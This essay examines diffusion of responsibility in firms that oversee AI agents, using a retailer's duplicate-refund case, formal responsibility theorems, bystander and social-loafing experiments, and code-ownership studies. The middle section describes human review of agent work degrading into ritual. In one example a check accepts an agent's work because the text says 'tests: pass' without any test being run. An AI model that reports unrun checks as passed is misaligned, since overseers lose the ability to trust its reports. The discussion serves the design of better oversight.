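The main idea of the proof is that people share responsibility when one of them could have ended the decision early. Suppose one person can either reject a change, which ends the matter, or pass it to a second person, who is free to approve or reject it. If the second person approves it, both are responsible, because the first could have rejected it. A procedure without diffusion therefore can't let anyone end the matter early in this way, and every path through it has to end with one person who can still choose any result.

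A triage step can leave one person responsible for an approved change. A clerk reads each proposed change and sends it to either the head of data or the head of support, whose decision is final. If the clerk sends it to the head of support, who approves it, the head of support alone is responsible. The head of data had no say, and the clerk couldn't have guaranteed a rejection because either head might have approved the change.

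Letting the clerk also reject incomplete requests would spoil the arrangement, because the clerk could then have stopped any change and would share responsibility for every release. The same thing would happen if the head of data did the triage and could keep a case instead of passing it on. Both variations seem convenient and harmless, and a busy firm would probably adopt them.

The theorem doesn't hold in reverse, so an elected dictatorship can still have diffusion. In Naumov and Tao's example, Congress passes a bill under the US Constitution, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Both are responsible for the bill's failure, since the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto. The claim in the paper's introduction that this procedure isn't an elected dictatorship is a slip that doesn't affect the theorem. The procedure meets the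 paper's formal definition because Congress can secure either result from the outset.

The theorem also leaves out simultaneous votes. Suppose three team heads vote simultaneously and two approvals are enough to release a change. None of them can guarantee a rejection, because the other two might approve. There is no diffusion, but nobody is responsible even if all three approve a disastrous change. If the heads instead vote openly, one after another, diffusion returns. After the first head votes no, each of the other two can block the change by also voting no, so both are responsible if it passes.

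A firm with short approval chains can check them for these problems by hand, as here. Three approvers voting yes or no can produce only eight combinations of votes, but 40 can produce more than a trillion. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion* shows that there is probably no efficient general method for checking procedures described by compact rules, even when everyone acts once in a fixed order.

The theorem's weakest premise is its definition of responsibility, which leaves out what anyone knew or should have known. The four teams that could have stopped the duplicate refunds therefore count as equally responsible. A chief executive who could overturn every approval and every rejection would be solely responsible for all of them, including those the executive never saw. Thompson's objection to the hierarchical model applies here too.

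The theorem also doesn't show that sharing responsibility is a mistake. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 80% of bad changes. Two reviewers who miss things independently will catch more than 80% between them if each catches at least 56%. The retailer could accept some diffusion of responsibility in return for a second review, provided that adding it doesn't make both reviewers much less careful.

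### More approvals than anyone can read

An approver with the final say may not have time to review the work properly. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) consider firms where agents write software, automated checks run on each change, and a person signs off before release. They define a responsibility vacuum as a situation in which a decision takes effect although nobody has both authority over it and the capacity to understand it.

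Authority is the formal right to make the decision, whether or not the person understands it. Capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what went into the decision, what it changes and how it might fail. An expert without enough time, or without access to the code and records, lacks capacity. A vacuum can exist even when the decision turns out well, whereas a responsibility gap concerns an outcome that has already happened.

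Romanchuk and Bondar compare the rate at which decisions arrive with the rate at which people can verify them. They give no worked numbers, but the retailer can serve as an example. Suppose each of its 120 agents submits five changes or payments a day, for a total of 600 approvals, and a reviewer needs 20 minutes to understand each one. The retailer's four reviewers each work eight hours a day, or 1,920 minutes in total, which leaves 3.2 minutes per approval. They could review 96 properly. Reviewing all 600 would take 25 people who did nothing else.

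Romanchuk and Bondar argue that approval turns into a ritual as decisions outpace reviewers. The reviewer still signs, but relies on substitutes for understanding, such as a green mark showing that the automated tests passed. The firm can't easily detect this, because its records look the same whether the reviewer read the change or only clicked a button. After an accident, the reviewer can point to the test results, but the only evidence for those results may be the agent's own report. In one of the paper's schematic examples, a program accepts an agent's work because the text contains the words "tests: pass", without running any tests.

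They describe the shift as sudden and say that even partial verification is impossible once the time per decision falls too low. This seems too strong. The retailer's reviewers could pick 96 of the 600 approvals at random and spend the full 20 minutes on each. Any one approval would then have a 16% chance of a proper review. If ten approvals in a day shared the same fault, as the duplicate refunds did, the reviewers would have about an 83% chance of reading at least one of them. They might read it too late to stop the first payments, but they would know about the fault that day instead of on Monday.

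Romanchuk and Bondar rule this out by assumption. In their model, every decision needs its own signature, nobody takes responsibility for decisions in batches, and the firm favors speed over careful checking. These conditions probably hold in many firms, but a firm can change them.

Their most surprising claim is that more automated checks make the vacuum worse. Checks are quicker to read than code, so a reviewer short of time reads the checks. As reviewers get used to this, they look at the code less often and become less able to understand it, so their capacity falls even if their hours stay the same. More checks could have misled someone about the refund agent, since twenty more tests on the same saved lookup results would also have passed.

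But checks can also help reviewers keep up. If a new check rejects 200 faulty changes before they reach a person, the retailer's reviewers have 4.8 minutes for each of the remaining 400. If another check reliably settles a question that used to take five minutes, a proper review takes 15 minutes instead of 20, and the team can do 128 a day. Finding out whether the good effects outweigh the bad ones would take data, which Romanchuk and Bondar don't have. They treat the vacuum as a consequence of their assumptions that needs no empirical validation. They also decline to say how to measure a meaningful review, so a firm has to set its own figure for how long one takes, like the 20 minutes used here.

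They offer firms three options:

- **Slow down.** The retailer would cap approvals at 96 a day, which is less than one per agent and would defeat much of the purpose of having agents.
- **Assign responsibility for batches or whole systems.** One person might answer for all refunds, set a daily limit on payments, and watch the totals without reading each case.
- **Let the system decide.** The firm would accept liability for whatever happens and stop pretending that a person had approved each decision. Romanchuk and Bondar admit that this formalizes the vacuum instead of removing it.

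The second option looks best for the retailer, but it works only if the person in charge of refunds understands how the refund, lookup and ledger systems interact. Otherwise, the same responsibility vacuum would exist one level up. Hiring 21 more reviewers would also work for now, but if the number of agents doubled, the retailer would need 50 reviewers instead of 25.

Software can read changes as fast as other software writes them, but whether AI-assisted review raises human capacity depends on what it gives the reviewer. A tool that shows the reviewer the three lines of a change that affect refunds might cut a proper review from 20 minutes to five. The team could then handle 384 approvals a day, still short of 600. A tool that only reports that a change looks safe adds another green mark without making a proper review faster.

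The retailer could go further and let an AI reviewer approve changes by itself. A current model may well understand a change better than a person who has 3.2 minutes to review it. This could end the vacuum as literally defined, because the AI reviewer would have both authority and capacity. But the board can't impose consequences on an AI reviewer, so someone else has to answer for it.

The AI reviewer's owner has a job that is at least feasible. The four human reviewers could recheck 96 of the AI's decisions a day, or 1,920 over 20 working days. If the AI wrongly approved 1% of changes, they would expect to find about 19 of these errors in that time. The owner would then know roughly how often the AI fails and on what kinds of change. No one knows this much about the people clicking through 600 approvals. However, the sample would provide little information about very rare failures and none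 about faults that the human reviewers also miss.

### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a more sweeping claim. They argue that once AI agents are autonomous enough, a group of people and agents may have no legitimate way to divide responsibility among its members, whatever audits or oversight boards a firm adds. In their model, each member receives a share of responsibility for each type of outcome, and the shares have to satisfy four axioms:

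- **Attributability:** only members whose actions affect the probability of the outcome get a share.
- **Foreseeability:** a member's share can't exceed the probability of the outcome, given that member's action and knowledge.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share reaches a fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

In one formal model, an agent's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how often the agent does things its human supervisor would not approve, and the second is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent that scores 0.9 on both has an autonomy of 0.81.

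The claimed impossibility arises only where people and AI agents form a loop, so that each member's output eventually influences that member again. At the retailer, the refund agent might send requests to the ledger agent, a finance clerk might correct the ledger, and the corrections might change how the refund agent handles later cases. The autonomy threshold is 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of members in the smallest such loop, or about 0.67 for these three. If every AI agent in such loops scores above the threshold, then under the theorem no division of responsibility can satisfy all four axioms.

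Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that autonomy limits how well anyone in the loop can foresee what the loop will produce, so no member's share of responsibility can exceed 1 minus the autonomy score. In a three-member loop with a score of 0.81, each member can take at most 19%, for a total of 57%. Nobody is responsible for the remaining 43%, because people outside the loop had no effect on the outcome. In the paper's own example, a trading system with a three-member loop, autonomy starts at 0.621, just below the threshold above which some responsibility has no owner. Raising it to 0.700 leaves 10% without an owner.

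But the step from autonomy to foresight doesn't hold. Suppose the retailer's loop ends each day with the books either balanced or not. Whatever the clerk knows, the probabilities of the two results must add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. Yet with an autonomy of 0.81, the argument caps both at 0.19. Unpredictable colleagues make it hard to predict how one day will differ from another, but the clerk can still know that a result is common. The theorem is wrong as stated, because if the two results are equally likely, giving each member a third of the responsibility satisfies all four axioms as long as the fixed minimum is no higher than a third.

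Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran the model on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions to the theorem. But they calculated the unassigned share with the theorem's own formula, so the runs could not have exposed the error. They say the runs check only internal consistency, not whether the model fits real systems.

Even a repaired theorem would need axioms that suit a firm. The foreseeability axiom works badly for rare accidents. If a fault has a one in a thousand chance of affecting a given refund, then under the axiom no member can take more than 0.1% of the responsibility for it, even if the agents have no autonomy. Yet the fault is almost certain to occur at least once in a year of refunds, and it would meet Thompson's test of whether people should have expected mistakes of that kind.

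The completeness axiom treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to divide up, which doesn't fit the case of the two data engineers who queued the same change. It also allows AI agents to hold shares, so a division that put 80% of the responsibility on the refund agent and the ledger agent together could count as complete, although neither could answer to the board. One person who has to explain the whole outcome would be more useful to the retailer than shares that add up to 1.

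The attributability axiom does not distinguish between helping to cause an outcome and having a duty to deal with it. Tibebu and Shemtaga say a firm violates the first two axioms if it names a human overseer who had no effect on the outcome. But the finance clerk who recovers overpayments had no effect on the outcome either, and still has a duty to deal with it. If the overseer can also stop payments, the overseer does affect the outcome and the objection no longer applies.

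They suggest that assigning responsibility to groups instead of individuals may avoid the impossibility, and firms already do this when they make a team the owner of an agent. Oddly, the model also implies that adding people to a loop makes responsibility easier to assign in full, since a ten-member loop has a threshold of 0.9. This is the opposite of the problem of many hands. The duplicate refunds fall outside the theorem because nobody's corrections reached the refund agent before Monday, so there was no loop that weekend.

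## Experiments on people who share a duty to act or check

Since the 1960s, psychologists have compared how people act when they share a duty and when they hold it alone. They first studied emergencies and later studied people who check work, which is closer to what a firm's staff do when they oversee agents.

### The seizure experiment

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) set out to explain why witnesses to a murder might not help. Newspapers had reported that 38 New Yorkers watched from their apartments as a man killed Kitty Genovese, and that none of them called the police. The experiment doesn't depend on that story, which was at least partly wrong. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the police file showed that some of the witnesses had tried to help.

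Darley and Latané recruited 72 students, put each one alone in a small room, and had them discuss college life over an intercom. Every other voice was a recording. Only one microphone worked at a time, so a student couldn't tell what the other listeners were doing, and the experimenter claimed not to be listening. One recorded speaker said he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help, and after about two minutes the sound cut off. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room and report the seizure, and ended the trial if the student hadn't done so within six minutes.

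| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported before the sound cut off | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who thought they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, while 38% of those who thought four others were listening never did. Many of those who never reported it had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still deciding what to do rather than indifferent. The students also said that the other listeners hadn't affected them. A firm that asks its engineers whether a shared alert channel slows them down may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

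Darley and Latané suggest that a bystander in a group feels less responsible, expects less blame, and can assume that somebody has already acted. The last is the easiest to fix. If the retailer's alert shows that nobody has taken it on, an engineer can't assume that a colleague is dealing with it. Uncertainty may matter too. After the experiment, 26 of 65 students said they hadn't known exactly what was happening, and 20 had suspected it was faked. An alert that reads "we paid for this coat twice" leaves much less room for such doubt than one that reads "refund total high".

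### When the effect weakens

The seizure experiment was small, and its effect was unusually large. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) pooled 105 results from research between the 1960s and 2010, with over 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. By a common conversion, if 60% of people would help when alone, about 44% would help with others present.

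The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, when the perpetrator was present, and when helping carried a physical risk. In some dangerous situations, the presence of other people didn't reduce helping at all. In an earlier experiment by Fischer's team, reported by the British Psychological Society, when a small, skinny man became violent toward a woman, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those with someone beside them. When the man was large, the figures were 44% and 40%.

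Fischer and colleagues suggest that the bystander effect is weaker in dangerous emergencies because people recognize them faster and may welcome physical support from other bystanders. Only the first explanation is very relevant to refunds, because switching off an agent doesn't take physical help. The role of recognition is another reason to make alerts specific. The effect was also weaker among people who weren't strangers, which is mildly encouraging for a firm whose engineers know one another.

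### Less from each person, more from the group

Whether a victim gets help depends on how many bystanders there are and how willing each one is to help. If each of n bystanders independently helps with probability P, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)^n. Darley and Latané used this formula to work out what would have happened with real groups. By the time the sound cut off, 31% of students who believed four others were listening had reported the seizure. At that rate, a group of five would have given the victim an 84% chance of help, compared with 85% for one student alone and 86% for a group of two.

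So the extra bystanders delayed help for the victim. After 45 seconds, there was about a 50% chance that a lone listener had helped, while in a group of five nobody would have moved yet. A delay of a minute or two matters in a seizure but hardly matters for refunds. However, people take hours to answer weekend alerts, and if the delay grew in proportion, it could cost the retailer a good deal.

People on real streets seem to help even more often. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) examined security camera footage of public conflicts, from mild arguments to serious violence, in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. They coded 219 clips for acts such as calming gestures, pulling an aggressor away or looking after a victim. At least one bystander stepped in in 91% of the clips, and each additional bystander raised the odds of someone helping by about 10%.

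This doesn't refute the bystander effect, because Philpot and colleagues didn't test whether each person was less likely to act in a larger crowd. The average clip had 16 bystanders, of whom about four intervened. They defined helping generously, counting even a single calming gesture, but the footage had no sound, so they missed anyone who only spoke up. All the clips came from inner-city areas with many bars and restaurants, where people may behave differently than elsewhere.

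The formula overestimates how often someone helped in these conflicts. If 16 people each independently had a 23% chance of acting, someone would step in more than 98% of the time. Part of the shortfall must come from clips with few bystanders, but people in the same place probably also take cues from one another. A firm that adds watchers shouldn't expect them to act independently.

Whether bystanders can see or talk to each other seems to affect how often groups help. In *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, Stalder (2008) reanalyzed Latané and Nida's 1981 review of more than 50 studies. When bystanders knew about each other but couldn't communicate, groups would have helped 89% of the time, compared with 82% for lone individuals. The group figure was calculated with a formula, because each of these studies had tested only one real person at a time. When bystanders could see or talk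 to each other, larger groups were no more likely to help than smaller ones, and by one analysis groups helped less often than individuals. People may take others' inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Stalder also looked at three studies of requests for help by email or online, two of which used real groups. When a request went to more people, each person was less likely to answer, but the sender was more likely to get at least one answer. This agrees with the experiments on the volunteer's dilemma, where larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer.

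The retailer's alert channel is partly like an email and partly like a crowded room. The engineers are in different places, but they can all see that an alert has gone unanswered for half an hour. They might take that silence as evidence that the alert isn't serious. Paging each engineer separately would remove that cue, but then they couldn't see whether someone had already responded.

### Two people watching one machine

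Overseeing agents mostly means checking work that turns out to be fine, which seldom resembles an emergency. The main risk is that people check less carefully. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) defines social loafing as putting less effort into a task in a team than alone. For example, people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when they do it with others. They loaf more under three conditions that a second check often meets: nobody can tell who contributed what, their partner is good at the task, and everyone's contribution is the same.

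Human redundancy means giving the same check to more than one person. In parallel redundancy, they work at the same time, like two pilots monitoring an autopilot. In sequential redundancy, one checks after the other, like two nurses who each calculate a dose. The retailer would have parallel redundancy if finance and platform both watched payments, and sequential redundancy if the head of data and then the head of support had to approve each change.

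Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested the parallel kind. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. Alongside two other tasks, they monitored an automated system that made 144 diagnoses of the plant's reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis, they had to open two readings. Some participants did this alone, while the others shared the job with the person at the next desk and knew that only the pair's combined result would count.

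People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses, or 78%. People with a partner checked 85, or 59%. Each pair covered 125 diagnoses, and both partners checked about 44 of those. People with partners also checked slightly less as the session went on, while those working alone checked slightly more.

Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing cancelled out the benefit of the second person, because the pairs' 125 was not significantly more than the 112 for people working alone. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since the experiment had few pairs and could easily have missed a modest gain. Still, the pairs covered 87% of the diagnoses, while two people who chose cases independently and each worked as hard as those working alone would have covered about 95%.

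The plant's automation never failed in that experiment, so there were no errors to find. Cymek's follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included failures. People with a partner found 25% fewer of them than people working alone, and a pair's combined result was no better than one person's. But some participants with partners expected feedback on their own performance. They checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs found more failures than individuals did.

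This result is probably the most useful one here for a firm because it suggests a cheap remedy. If finance and platform both watch payments, the retailer can log which cases each person opens and tell each person how many faults they caught. The feedback has to cover individuals because the people who loafed already knew that someone would evaluate their team.

### Checking after someone else

Cymek's 2024 experiments tested sequential redundancy. Participants searched 320 blurry images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E, which appeared in about one image in ten. They used the mouse to move a small window that sharpened the part of the image under it, so Cymek could measure how much of each image they examined and how long they took.

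In the first experiment, which was blinded, second inspectors couldn't see what the first had marked. Among the 60 people analyzed, there was no measurable loafing. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent people. Pairs also raised more false alarms.

In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but that Cymek had scripted. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images and then stopped, which left nine targets unmarked in the last 80 images.

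| Role | Seconds per image | Found of the last nine targets | False alarms in 320 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First inspector | 8.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second inspector | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| First and second combined | 16.0 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. With about 20 people in each group, only a large difference would have been detectable, so the second comparison is weak evidence that second inspectors worked as hard as people working alone. The combined result was nearly as good as in the blinded experiment, so hiding the first inspector's marks made little difference overall.

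The difference in false alarms was clearer. Second inspectors raised far fewer than people working alone, which suggests that they marked only what they were fairly sure of. They still found about as many of the last nine targets, so this caution did no measurable harm in the experiment. It could do harm in a firm if the head of support hesitates to question a change that the head of data has already approved. An unnecessary question takes a few minutes, while the duplicate refunds went on for a weekend, so the retailer would want its second approver to ask even when unsure.

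Cymek also reviews earlier experiments in which second checkers reduced their effort more clearly. In one, people who proofread a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable colleague did not. In another, second checkers of simulated chemical production did substantially less checking when they could see a reliable partner's results, perhaps because they also had other tasks. So a second check may become less careful as the first one gets better, which matters when the first check comes from a machine that is nearly always right.

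Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for cracks, scratches and bad soldering in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The rest believed a robot arm had already inspected the boards and marked the defects. The inspection was fake, but the marks were correct until the last quarter of the experiment, when five defects were left unmarked.

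The two groups uncovered about the same share of each board, spent about the same time on it, and rated their own effort similarly. But the people working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects, compared with 4.2 for those working alone. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the people working with the robot looked at the boards without paying full attention. If so, a firm couldn't detect the problem by recording how long its reviewers spend on each case. It would have to plant known faults and count how many the reviewers catch, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans.

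The finding needs replication. It rests on five defects, and the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to be one-sided, which would make the two-sided value about 0.06. Participants also signed up for either a "human–robot collaboration" study or a "visual inspection" study, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Even if the people working with the robot did pay less attention, they and the robot together missed only about two of the 96 defects, while people working alone missed about a fifth.

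### What another checker adds

Suppose two of the retailer's reviewers would each catch 80% of faulty changes when working alone. If they miss faults independently, together they will miss 20% × 20% = 4% of them. But if each checks less carefully because the other is also checking, and catches a quarter fewer faults, the drop Cymek found in the simulated plant, then each catches 60% and together they miss 40% × 40% = 16%. That is four times as many as before, and only slightly less than the 20% that one careful reviewer would miss. If only the second reviewer checks less carefully, the pair misses 8%.

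More reviewers don't necessarily solve this. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, in which each added person makes individuals about 15% less reliable. Two or three people then do better than one, but a large enough crew does worse. Applied to reviewers who start at 80%, the same assumption gives these results:

| Reviewers | Each one catches | All of them miss | All would miss if nobody relaxed |
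|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 68% | 10% | 4% |
| 3 | 58% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 42% | 7% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 19% | 13% | Almost none |

If effort kept falling by 15% with each added reviewer, a team of 13 would miss more than a single reviewer working alone would. Nobody has shown that effort keeps falling at this rate, and it probably levels off at some point. But under this assumption, the third reviewer adds little and the sixth does harm.

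The last column also assumes that reviewers miss faults independently, which can be false even if nobody relaxes. Suppose nobody on the team would recognize half of the faults that each reviewer misses. Then 10% of all faults get past everyone, and two reviewers both miss about another 1% through separate lapses, for a total of 11%. Individual feedback wouldn't reduce the 10%. The duplicate refunds were probably this kind of fault for the support team, since a second support reviewer would have relied on the same saved lookup results as the first. Someone from the data team might have noticed what was missing from those results.

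### Laboratories and workplaces

Most of these experiments assigned people to conditions at random, so researchers can conclude that the partner caused the difference, which they can't do from case studies of disasters. But the experiments leave out much of the conditions people work under in a firm. The participants in the checking experiments were mostly students who worked for an hour or two beside a stranger of equal rank, for up to €20 or course credit. They had no manager and no reputation to protect, and they would never face the consequences of a missed defect.

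These differences could change the results in either direction. An engineer whose name stays on an approval for years has a reason to be careful, like the participants who expected individual feedback. But careers can discourage people from objecting. In interviews that Cymek cites, health workers described a tendency to defer to authority when double-checking medicines, and they sometimes neglected the second check under time pressure. An experiment on strangers of equal rank can't measure how much harder it is to question a change that one's boss has approved. Cymek also thinks loafing may be greater in the field, because people feel observed in a laboratory. Firms can test this on their own staff, as Meta did in its trial of individual code reviewers.

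Over a year, two colleagues who check each other's work learn what the other tends to miss and could compensate for it, but they could also stop looking, especially if faults are rare. People are more likely to miss things they seldom see. The letter E appeared in a tenth of Cymek's images, whereas breast screening finds three to five cancers per thousand cases. Cymek's participants also knew exactly what a target looked like, but before that Friday nobody had told the retailer's reviewers that two customer records for one person could be a fault.

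## What studies of software ownership found

Large software firms had to decide who looks after shared code long before they had AI agents. Their version-control systems record who made each change, so researchers can test on real projects whether code with a clear owner has fewer faults. Nearly all of this research concerns conventional software. But agents also consist of code, instructions and settings that people edit, so a firm could measure ownership of the retailer's refund agent or lookup tool in the same way.

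### How researchers measure ownership

In most of these studies, an owner is whoever made the most changes, even if nobody gave that person the job. *Code Ownership* (Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn, 2024) compares the two usual measures, which are the share of changes to a file that a developer made and the share of its lines that the developer wrote. By either measure, developers with a share above 5% are major contributors and the rest are minor contributors. Ownership is strong if the top contributor has a large share, and weak if many people each did a little.

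Suppose six engineers made 50 changes to the retailer's lookup tool over the past year, and the tool now has 1,000 lines of code.

| Engineer | Changes | Share of changes | Lines in the current tool | Share of lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60% | 250 | 25% |
| B | 12 | 24% | 150 | 15% |
| C | 4 | 8% | 60 | 6% |
| D | 2 | 4% | 40 | 4% |
| E | 1 | 2% | 500 | 50% |
| F | 1 | 2% | 0 | 0% |

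A is the top contributor when ownership is measured by changes, with 60% of them, and the tool has three major and three minor contributors. E is the top contributor when it is measured by current lines, having rewritten half the tool in a single change, and F isn't counted because someone later replaced everything F wrote. A would probably be a better person to call than E if the tool failed.

Disagreements like this are common. Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn compared the two measures on 25 releases of seven open-source systems. For the typical file, the measures had no developer in common in five of the systems, and the overlap was 25% and 40% in the other two. This is probably mainly because the researchers counted only the changes made for the current release, while a line counts until somebody replaces it. Between 19% and 67% of files had no changes in that period, so they had no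 owner when ownership was measured by changes.

Both measures also leave out people who only review code. Thongtanunam and other colleagues studied these reviewers in two large open-source systems, Qt and OpenStack. According to the abstract in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Code Ownership Revisited* (2016), between 67% and 86% of the developers who contributed to a module had written none of its code.

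A firm can also declare who owns each part of its code. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a project can list these people in a file called CODEOWNERS. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (2025) describes how GitHub then requests their review whenever someone changes their part. A declared owner is responsible for the code but may not be the measured owner, who probably knows it. For example, the lookup tool's declared owner might be a manager who has never edited it.

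### Ownership and failures in Windows

In the best-known study, *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues examined Windows Vista and Windows 7. They found that the number of minor contributors and the top contributor's share were both related to faults before release and failures after it. According to Borg, Tornhill and Mones (2023), in *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues*, components with more minor contributors had more defects, even after controlling for size, complexity and amount of change. The Windows researchers recommended that firms review minor contributors' changes more carefully and that these contributors discuss their plans with someone who knows the component.

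In an earlier Microsoft study, *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili examined whether failures depend on how a component's contributors are spread across the organization, a question closer to the retailer's problem. They calculated eight measures for each of 3,404 binaries, the compiled files that make up Windows Vista. Three were counts of the engineers who had edited the binary, those who had since left the company, and the edits. The other five described how the contributors and their edits were distributed over the organization chart.

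One of those five measures identifies the lowest-ranking person whose staff made more than 75% of the edits. In the paper's example, one manager's group made 190 of a file's 250 edits, or 76%, so the file had a clear owner two levels below the heads of the company's three divisions. Nagappan and colleagues expected trouble when nobody low in the hierarchy met the threshold, because it would be unclear who should approve a risky fix or follow up a problem. If support, data and finance had each made a third of the edits to the retailer's whole path from lookup to payment, nobody below the chief executive would meet the threshold.

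Nagappan and colleagues then used the eight measures to predict which binaries would be prone to failure in the six months after release. They did the same with five sets of more conventional measures.

| Information used | Flagged binaries that were failure-prone | Failure-prone binaries that the model flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of change to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% |
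| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies on other code | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| How much of the code the tests ran | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organizational model did best on both counts. It did about as well when the researchers repeatedly built it from two-thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest. But organizational structure doesn't explain all of its lead, because one of its eight measures was the number of edits, which was also one of the three measures in the model of how much the code had changed. A statistical check suggested that all eight measures contributed to the prediction. The researchers didn't report how well the five organization-chart measures would have done alone.

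The same paper shows how quickly knowledge of a component disperses. The average binary that had shipped in an earlier Windows version had 31 engineers working on it for Vista, but only two of them had contributed to it in Windows Server 2003, the previous release. If a firm treats past contributors as owners, most of them may therefore have moved on by the next release.

### Replications

The Microsoft result mostly holds within Microsoft. In *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015) repeated the analysis on individual files and directories in Office and Exchange as well as Windows. Borg and colleagues report that weakly owned files and directories again had more defects.

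Other results are less consistent. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) examined two open-source programs, Eclipse and Firefox, as well as Windows Vista. Ownership was related to faults in all three, but the strength of the effects varied. *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, 2014) examined seven open-source Java projects. Borg and colleagues report that this study found no correlation between a file's ownership and its defects after allowing for file size. According to *Governing the Commons* (Sundelin, Gonzalez-Huerta and colleagues, 2024), a 2015 follow-up did find a relationship, but ownership mattered little compared with a module's size, the number of recent changes or the number of developers.

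In *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams*, Koana, Le and colleagues (2024) studied nine projects at Brightsquid, a Canadian healthcare software company where 52 developers had contributed code. They found no strong correlation between the number of bugs in a file and either its number of minor contributors or its total number of developers. Bugs did correlate significantly with the number of major contributors, although the Microsoft studies had led people to expect that this group would do the least harm.

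The 5% threshold may explain part of this. A file needs at least 21 changes before any contributor's share can fall below 5%. A Windows binary combines many files and easily passes that number, but a typical file at a small company might not. The threshold may therefore separate newcomers from experts at Microsoft but make nearly everyone a major contributor at Brightsquid. This wouldn't explain why the number of major contributors was related to bugs and the total number of developers wasn't. However, a statistically significant correlation can still be weak, so those two results may differ less than they seem.

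The choice of measure affects the results too. In Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn's models for predicting which files would have defects, the share of changes was the most useful measure, while the share of lines ranked much lower. They recommend the share of changes for planning quality work and the share of lines for accountability, such as establishing who wrote something. The share of changes may have had an unfair advantage, though, because it also shows whether anyone changed the file during the release, and typically only about 2% of unchanged files had defects.

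Firms can't easily check which of these results apply to them. Koana and colleagues reviewed 79 papers on software ownership from 2005 to 2022 and found that only three had both public data and public code. They also found 28 different definitions of ownership, so some of the apparent contradictions may arise because the studies measured different things.

### Does weak ownership cause defects?

If the retailer only wants to know where to look for faults, a correlation may be enough, because it could test weakly owned tools more thoroughly without knowing why they fail. But if it wants to prevent faults by giving every tool a clear owner, it needs to know that weak ownership causes them. The first page of the 2011 Windows paper, reproduced in Bacchelli's lecture slides *Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems*, notes that managers can change ownership by policy, unlike a component's size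 or dependencies.

The correlation could have other explanations. A tool that many agents call may need changes from many teams and also be hard to get right. Limiting who could edit it would then leave the faults in place and perhaps delay the fixes. Faults can also create minor contributors, such as an engineer from another team who repairs one urgent bug. Controlling for size and complexity helps with the first problem, but tools of equal size can still differ in how many callers rely on them. None of these studies assigned strong or weak ownership at random, which would have dealt with both problems.

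Even if weak ownership causes defects, diffusion of responsibility may not be the reason. Minor contributors may know less about the code, as Bird and colleagues imply by calling them "low-expertise developers". Or the contributors may be experts who misunderstand one another's plans. The retailer should have an expert check newcomers' changes if the problem is lack of knowledge, but if it is diffusion, the retailer should put one person in charge even where everyone is an expert. Records of who changed what don't show whether anyone held back because others were involved, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

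Good ownership of each component also doesn't guarantee that the path through them works. Even if the lookup tool, the refund agent and the ledger agent had each had a single devoted expert, the duplicate refunds would still have happened. All three components would have scored as excellent on most ownership measures.

### The case for collective ownership

Some software developers think it is a mistake to give each piece of code an owner. Borg and colleagues explain that under collective ownership, every developer has a duty to change any file that needs it. Supporters argue that work then continues when someone is on vacation, less knowledge is lost when someone quits, and people care about the whole system instead of just their own part. At the retailer, a support engineer who noticed the extra customer records could have fixed the lookup tool without waiting for the data team.

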